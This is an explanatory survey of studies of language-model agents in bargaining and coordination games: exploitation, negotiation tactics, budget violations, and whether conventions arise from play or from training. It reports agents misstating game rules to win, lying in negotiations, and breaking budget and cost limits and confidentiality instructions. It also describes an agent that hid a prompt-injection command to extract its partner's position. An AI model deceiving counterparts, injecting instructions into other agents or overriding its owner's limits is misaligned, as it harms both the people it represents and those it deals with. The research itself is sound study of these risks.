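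An agent that asked for every coin when it valued them more, and for none otherwise, would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner. The trained cooperators averaged less, so they must have given up coins even in rounds when they valued them more.

Reciprocity removes the reward for greed. With a reciprocator as partner, a greedy agent earned 30.0 points and a cooperator 37.1, so an agent that learns from its own payoff has a reason to cooperate. But reciprocators earned 41.6 points with their own copies, about 17 per cent less than cooperators did with theirs. Two of the eight training runs for reciprocators turned greedy. If those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, and more than half of the shortfall would come from unreliable training rather than from reciprocity itself.

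Agents lose no deals by reciprocating in this game, because the program always divides the coins, but in the demand game each retaliation would cause a clash.

### Learning to exploit a fixed model

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to play the coin game against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its partner, and the gap kept widening. They repeated the training three times and averaged the results.

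Sometimes the small model misstated the rules. For example, when it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, although the claim contradicts the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors. The program also revealed both hands and both proposals after every round, so GPT-OSS-120B had evidence of what its partner was doing and time to respond.

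Training against GPT-5 Nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced a similar pattern, but the researchers ran that test only once. Neither test shows whether more reasoning would have protected the larger models.

The same training produced cooperation instead when the opponent was a frozen reciprocator. The comparison somewhat favours the reciprocator, because it had trained on this exact game and GPT-OSS-120B had not.

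### A cheap dish at an expensive table

Agents can also exploit a partner without being trained to. In one of the six games that Shi and colleagues studied, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. Each diner earns 3 points a round if all five order the cheap dish, and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner always earns more by ordering the expensive dish, because the others cover most of the cost. Before ordering, each diner announces what it will order.

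Shi and colleagues placed one Llama 4 Maverick agent with four copies of either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 for ten rounds. When Llama announced first, each GPT-5.2 agent earned 2.37 points and each Opus agent earned 2.62. The four copies would have earned almost exactly these amounts if they had always ordered the expensive dish. If they did, Llama's own payoff shows how often it ordered the cheap one.

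| Llama's partners | Llama announces | Llama's points per round | Llama's cheap orders (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 0.02 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Last | −0.10 | 55% |

Llama could have earned 2 points a round by always ordering the expensive dish. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents saw every order and rated their trust in one another after each round.

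The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, so that it orders the cheap dish when others announce that they will. This is doubtful because five Llama agents playing together mostly announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so Llama may simply favour cheap orders. However, when playing with GPT-5.2, Llama ordered the cheap dish more often if it had received all four announcements first, which suggests that the announcements had some influence.

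Ignoring announcements would have protected Llama in the restaurant game, but it would lose points in games where partners are honest. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, copies of Opus 4.6 kept every announcement they made. A player that ignored them might choose too little effort and lower the whole group's reward. Outside the restaurant game, the payoff gaps were much smaller, at most 0.45 points.

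### Begging, insults and lies

An agent can also bargain hard through what it writes. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested such tactics on GPT-4, which is now obsolete. Their platform, NegotiationArena, includes price negotiations, resource trades and an ultimatum game with counter-offers. An agent told to fake desperation and beg could raise its payoff by 20 per cent when negotiating against an ordinary GPT-4.

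Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, an agent told to humiliate its opponent got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that ended in an unequal split. But it averaged about $49 out of $100, no more than an ordinary agent, because some of its talks ended without a deal. For example, an average of $65 per deal would mean that about a quarter of its talks failed.

The ordinary GPT-4 had habits that made it easy to exploit. Its next price tended to lie near the midpoint of the two latest proposals. If a seller asks for 60, a buyer who offers 40 sets the midpoint at 50, while a buyer who offers 20 sets it at 40. An agent that meets its partner halfway therefore rewards an extreme opening. When the researchers told a GPT-4 buyer that the item was worth many times what it had cost to make, 41 per cent of its counter-offers were even higher than the seller's asking price.

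A seller with a fixed lowest price can resist buyers who falsely claim they cannot pay more. But if that price is above the seller's cost, the seller also loses profitable sales when the claim is true.

More recent models do lie in negotiations, but lying does not reliably win. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios from business-school courses and used an AI judge to look for deception. The lie rate was about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 for GPT-5.2 and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in single or low double digits for xAI's models. Yet in simple price haggling, Sonnet 4.5 was among the weaker of the 13 models, while xAI's Grok 4 ranked fifth.

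### Broken budgets and loss-making sales

Some agents accept deals that their instructions tell them to reject. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all since superseded, haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent below the seller's cost to 20 per cent above the list price. Buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget, and sellers any price below their cost.

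| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

No buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the list price, so the rates at the lower budgets must have been higher than these averages. At the lowest budget, no price suited both sides, so the right choice was to walk away.

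A program that checks each price before the agent can accept it would stop these deals and the loss-making contracts that weaker models signed in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Zhu, Sun and colleagues did not test such a program. If its limits are right, it blocks no worthwhile deals, because every deal it blocks breaks the owner's limit. But wrong limits can lose the owner money. For example, if a seller's records listed an item's cost as $90 when it was really $80, the program would reject a profitable offer of $85. A developer could also screen models in advance, as *PieArena* did by admitting only models that reliably walked away when no deal was worth making.

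A budget check would not stop a buyer from overpaying within its budget. When given a generous budget, buyers sometimes paid more than the list price with every model except DeepSeek's two, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3. In the conversations the researchers read, the seller often asked for the budget early. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that number. A second check against the list price would catch such cases.

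Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budgets for buyers. An owner might therefore give the agent a smaller budget than the true one. Suppose a buyer values an item at $120 and would otherwise pay $100. If the smaller budget cuts the price by $9, the gain on each purchase rises from $20 to $29, and the buyer gains overall unless it loses more than 31 per cent of its deals. The saving may well be smaller in practice, since the lowest budgets in the study were at or below the seller's cost.

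The opposing model also affected the price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents with pairs in which a weaker model took one role. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weaker sellers got 7 to 14 per cent less. The sellers' figures measure the fall in price, although the researchers describe it as lost profit. In percentage terms, the loss of profit was larger. On an item that cost $80 and would have sold for $100, a 14 per cent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

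Holding out for a high price did not maximise profit. GPT-4o mini had the highest margin per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did reasonably well on both margin and number of deals, and earned 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

### Losses that people did not notice

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell the employees' real belongings without human approval of individual deals. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

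For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, whereas agents that simply demand more usually get better prices but lose sales.

One employee asked for an agent that talked like an unlucky cowboy who would be much happier if he had whatever he was trying to buy. This agent paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku was. The sad story may have worked better on the weaker model, though a single case is weak evidence.

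The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who think they got a fair deal have no reason to replace their agent or tell it to resist.

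These sales show that better prices were available to the people Haiku represented, but they were mostly one-off, so they do not show one agent repeatedly exploiting the same partner. It is less certain whether stronger models generally bargain better, since *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found no improvement with stronger models.

Asking for a tough agent made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could have missed a modest effect.

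### Warm and dominant agents

A much larger experiment did find that dominance matters. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). The same instructions could score high on both.

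Warm agents earned less per deal than cold ones, but they reached more deals and so earned more when failed talks were counted. Dominant agents earned more per deal but more often failed to reach one. In haggling over the chair, their larger gains per deal outweighed the lost deals, and they earned more overall. In the contract negotiations, they had no significant advantage once failed talks were counted.

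Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests a partner with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold. Accommodating agents with such poor alternatives would then be the least likely to walk away when pushed.

These results are correlations between instructions and outcomes. People who asked for a warm agent may have written better instructions in other ways too.

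One of the most successful agents at claiming value used prompt injection, which would hardly work on a person. It hid a command in its messages that got its partner to reveal its bargaining position. In the part of the command that MIT Sloan quotes, the agent told its partner that the answer would "not be visible to me" and asked it to "be as honest as possible". The agent then rejected any offer worse than what its partner had revealed. In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, it ranked first for claiming value but in the bottom 4 per cent for its partners' satisfaction.

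The best agent overall in that analysis planned its limits and tactics in writing before it negotiated, and had safeguards to keep partners from extracting the plan. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, so guarding its private information prevented few deals. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the safeguards separately from the planning. They also studied only single encounters, so a partner that had revealed its limit could not retaliate in a later one.

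## Whether the conventions are formed in play or recalled from training

If two agents each demand 50 of the 100 tokens in all ten rounds, the record is consistent with three explanations. They may have settled on the equal split because each saw the other ask for it. They may have recalled it from training, since a model's training text contains many equal splits and very likely papers about the demand game itself. Or they may have worked it out from the rules.

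### Observations that separate them

In round one there is no history, so the partner's behavior can't explain a model's demand. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examined first choices in a related game, collecting 2,000 from agents with no memory. If a model opens at 50 nearly every time, that habit is enough to explain later rounds of 50/50. Affonso's results rule out this habit for the Anthropic models, which demanded 41 or less on average. An opening of 50 also doesn't show whether the model remembered the number or calculated it.

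Repeating the same match many times gives a second kind of evidence. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a regular pattern as a norm only if the agents' effects on one another sustain it and if similar groups can settle on different patterns. The paper cites a survey of over 300 Indian villages in which nearly everyone within a village divided crops between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. If some pairs of agents running the same model with the same prompt settled on 50/50 and others on 60/40, the early rounds must have made the difference.

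A researcher can also replace the agent's history with an invented one, which is more useful than deleting it because deletion only returns the agent to its first-round behaviour. If the agent reads an invented record of 60/40 splits and continues with 60 or 40, it is following the record, but if it goes back to 50, it is following a tendency it had before the game.

Anagnou and Salge would also stop the agents from affecting each other's payoffs. In a demand game, a program could pay each player whatever that player asked for, up to 100, regardless of the other's demand. An agent that still asked for 50 could not be doing so to avoid conflicting with the other player's demand.

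### The naming-game dispute

Researchers have argued most about this problem in the naming game, where two players each pick a name and gain if the names match. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested the game with groups of 24 copies of one model. A program paired agents at random and showed each a list of ten letters to choose from, in a new random order each time. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The program showed each agent its own last five interactions but did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

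With each of the four models tested, all now superseded, the agents settled on a single shared letter. The winning letter varied from run to run, though some letters won far more often than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choices, so testing only those choices would not have predicted which letters won most often with these two models.

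In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8 per cent of first choices, but in 56.3 per cent by the third interaction. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. Training had given the model a bias towards M that appeared only once it had a history of earlier interactions. Training could also bias a model towards 50 in this way, even if its opening demands were scattered.

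Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing results from their training data. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also noted that the experiment's code keeps only the matched name after a success, which by itself makes later matches more likely.

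Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not explain agreement across a group, since different pairs first match on different names. They also asked the models whether the game involved one other player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The textbook advice for two players is to stick with the first name that works, and an agent that followed it would help keep the group divided. A model also cannot predict which letter will win just by recognising the game.

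That last point is strong, but another of their arguments is weaker. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival letter, and these could convert the rest once they made up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. They say this could not happen if the models were carrying out a strategy recalled from training. But a model could also recall the strategy of matching its partners, and an agent following that strategy would switch once enough partners used the rival letter.

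Barrie and Törnberg's questions are also limited, because a model may recognise a game when asked and still not use that knowledge in play. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open models on several classic games and found that recognising the games did not predict any of the models' behaviour.

In Bin Tareaf's naming game, showing every agent the names in the same order made agreement look like pure recall. Six models agreed after 50 interactions, the earliest point the program could detect. In the five whose transcripts survive, all of the first twenty interactions matched, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own order, the five still agreed on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions, so the shared order had hidden a period of adjustment. Ashery and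 colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so their results don't have this flaw.

On this evidence, the agents' habit of repeating what worked and some preference among the letters came from training, while their interactions determined which letter became the convention in a given run. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) provides evidence that interaction plays a real part, since its agents agreed on labels in a naming game that offered no rewards.

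In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated larger groups using choice probabilities taken from real models. As a group grew, one of two competing words won more often, until it won every time. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So a pair that always reaches the same split may not have recalled it from training, because how the model responds to its history could lead to that split in every match.

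### Why 50 has no disguise

Ashery and colleagues' best argument does not carry over to bargaining. The naming game rewards matching but gives no reason to pick Q over M, whereas 50 is the obvious choice when two equal players divide 100 tokens. They chose the naming game partly for this reason. In a footnote, they report informal trials from early 2024 in which most models' outputs cited the published literature as the basis for their ultimatum-game choices.

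Random labels don't help rule out recall in the demand game either. In games with two options, Affonso replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with randomly chosen letters so that the words cannot prompt a familiar answer. In the demand game, an agent's move is the number of tokens it stands to receive. A researcher could call a demand of 50 "option R", but the prompt would then have to explain that R claims 50 of the 100 tokens. If the total is changed to 86, an agent can still find the familiar equal split, 43 each, with one division.

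A better way to test for recall is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer earns fewer points. Bin Tareaf did this in an ultimatum game by giving the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. To maximize its points, a responder should then reject anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold there. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it lost points by using a threshold close to the one usually reported for people. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

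A similar change to the prisoner's dilemma is relevant to the last-round defections in Affonso's tournament. Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs so that cooperating was always best. Qwen3-32B then always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. A model can therefore reproduce the well-known ending of a game without working out whether that ending benefits it. Larger models may do better, but the ordinary version can't show whether they do, because recall and calculation lead to the same move.

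### Tokens worth 1 and 3

The demand game allows a comparable test. Let each token be worth $1 to player 1 and $3 to player 2, and tell both players so. An equal split of tokens and an equal split of money are now different divisions. If player 1 gets a tokens, the money is equal when

a = 3(100 − a)

which gives a = 75.

| Tokens (player 1/player 2) | Player 1's money | Player 2's money | What is equal |
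|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | $50 | $150 | Tokens |
| 60/40 | $60 | $120 | Neither |
| 75/25 | $75 | $75 | Money |

All three are equilibria. If a model has learned that 50 is the answer, it should ask for 50 in either role. If it aims for equal money, it should ask for 75 as player 1 and 25 as player 2. Changing the values to $2 and $3 should then move these demands to 60 and 40, whereas a model that had memorised 75 would still ask for 75.

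People tend to choose whichever kind of equality suits them. In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (Kim, Moser and Kagel, 1996), people bargained over chips with different exchange rates, and their offers generally reflected a self-serving idea of fairness. If players did the same in the demand game, player 1 would ask for 75 tokens to equalise the money and player 2 would ask for 50 to equalise the tokens, which adds up to more than the 100 available.

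This clash makes the test useful for studying conventions as well as openings. Suppose each player randomly opens by asking for either half the tokens or half the money. A quarter of pairs start at 50/50, a quarter at 75/25, a quarter with a clash, and a quarter at 50/25, with 25 tokens unclaimed. If the 50/50 and 75/25 pairs kept their starting splits, the same model would have reached two conventions through play. A researcher could give new pairs an invented history of one split or the other to separate the effect of the history from the effect of the opening.

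A demand of 50 would still not prove recall, because Nash's theory of bargaining also predicts it. The predicted division maximises the product of the two players' gains, here a × 3(100 − a), which is largest at a = 50 whatever the tokens are worth. Paying player 1 $20 after each clash would separate the explanations. Player 1's gain from a deal would then be a − 20, and the product would be largest at a = 60. An equal split of tokens would still be at a = 50, and an equal split of money at a = 75.

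Agents can calculate a split of equal value only if they know what the tokens are worth to each of them. In one exchange in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), two agents could each commit a number, and the ratio of the numbers set their shares of 100 tokens. A token was worth 80 to one agent and 1 to the other, but neither knew the other's value. The first called 50/50 "the cleanest fair outcome", and the second agreed and suggested that both commit 1. At that split, the first would receive 4,000 in value and the second 50. Because neither could calculate an equal-value split, their choice of equal tokens is little evidence of what they would have done with full information. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) designed an experiment with people to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows, and the same variation would be worth running with language-model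 agents.

Piche and colleagues' coin game also used unequal values, but it can't show which kind of equality a model prefers, because asking for everything was always to a player's advantage.

### The same game in four languages

If agents calculated their offers from the payoffs alone, changing the language of the talks should make little difference. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in 4,320 games between four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They prompted each agent to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, except in an English baseline. The table shows the results for the ultimatum game.

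| Language | Acceptance rate | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

The lower first offers in Punjabi and the lower acceptance rates in Punjabi and Gujarati were statistically significant. Talks also lasted longer in all three Indian languages. But the loss from failed talks was smaller than the acceptance rates suggest. If the players divided 100 units, their average payoffs add to 98 in English and 94 in Gujarati, so at most about 6 per cent of the Gujarati games can have ended with nothing for either side.

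The effect of language depended on the game. When a buyer and seller haggled over a price, it made no significant difference to how they divided the gain. When agents exchanged resources, they traded about 16 per cent more in the Indian languages, but their payoffs stayed nearly equal.

These differences could arise because models draw on different bargaining habits in different languages, or because they understand the rules less well in Punjabi. The English baseline also contained no instruction about language, so the instruction itself may have affected the results. A prompt telling agents to bargain only in English would have tested this. However, when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction and wrote it in the target language, the main pattern remained.

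### Results that depend on the set-up

The relative performance of models can also change with the game and with which parts of the prompt are included. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found this when they reran a 2024 benchmark in which six parties negotiate five issues over 24 rounds. They concluded that the benchmark does not support an objective comparison of negotiating skill. Its five games were also less varied than they seemed, since all concerned construction projects.

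Some of the agents' apparent behaviour came from the benchmark's software. The benchmark measured how often agents revealed their private scores. When a model left out a formatting tag, the program exposed the model's confidential text, which accounted for most of the leaks in the new runs. The scoring code also lowered one party's minimum by 10 points and, if the final proposal was invalid, counted an earlier one instead. Both scoring errors could make agents look more successful.

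Bin Tareaf's program originally replaced an unreadable reply with the first name on the list, which could produce a false convention. A demand game could have the same problem. If its program replaced unreadable demands with 50, two agents that both sent unreadable demands would appear to have agreed on an equal split.

Even when the program is correct, the prompt's wording can affect the results. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two moves lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A researcher should therefore check that a split persists under a rewritten prompt before attributing it to the history of play.

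### When one side gets a new version

When a firm upgrades its agent to a new model, the weights change, and so can any conventions the old model recalled from training. In Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

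The fall in cooperation across OpenAI's models may partly reflect size, since the series starts with a Mini model and ends with a smaller Nano. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, but that figure comes only from games against fixed programs.

Affonso warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but that figure comes from the 33-fold drop in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The defection rate nearly doubled between the two Mini models, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, which a partner that relied on the older model's cooperation would still notice.

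Demands in bargaining did not follow cooperation rates, so we can't tell from these shifts how an upgrade would change the shares. But suppose two agents have a long-standing convention in which agent A asks for 60 and agent B for 40. If one of them gets a new model and loses its history, it could open at 50.

| Agent replaced | Demands (A/B) | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60/40 | 60 | 40 |
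| A | 50/40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 60/50 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing A loses 10 tokens in the first round, while replacing B loses all 100. If A and B's new model clash three times before they settle again, the pair loses 300 tokens for lack of the record. A 50/50 convention would have survived either replacement, because the new model would have started with the same split. For a pair that expects upgrades, a split that every model already knows is safer than an unusual one.

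Giving B's new model the history could also preserve the unusual split. If the model reads twenty rounds of 60/40 and predicts that A will ask for 60 again, its best reply is still to ask for 40, regardless of how it usually plays other games.

The record preserves the convention only if the new model follows it. A more demanding version of A might read the same twenty rounds and still demand 70. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one fixed strategy with another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models playing against it changed their play within a few rounds. If B adjusted as quickly to a demand of 70, it would soon be getting 30 and the old convention would be gone.
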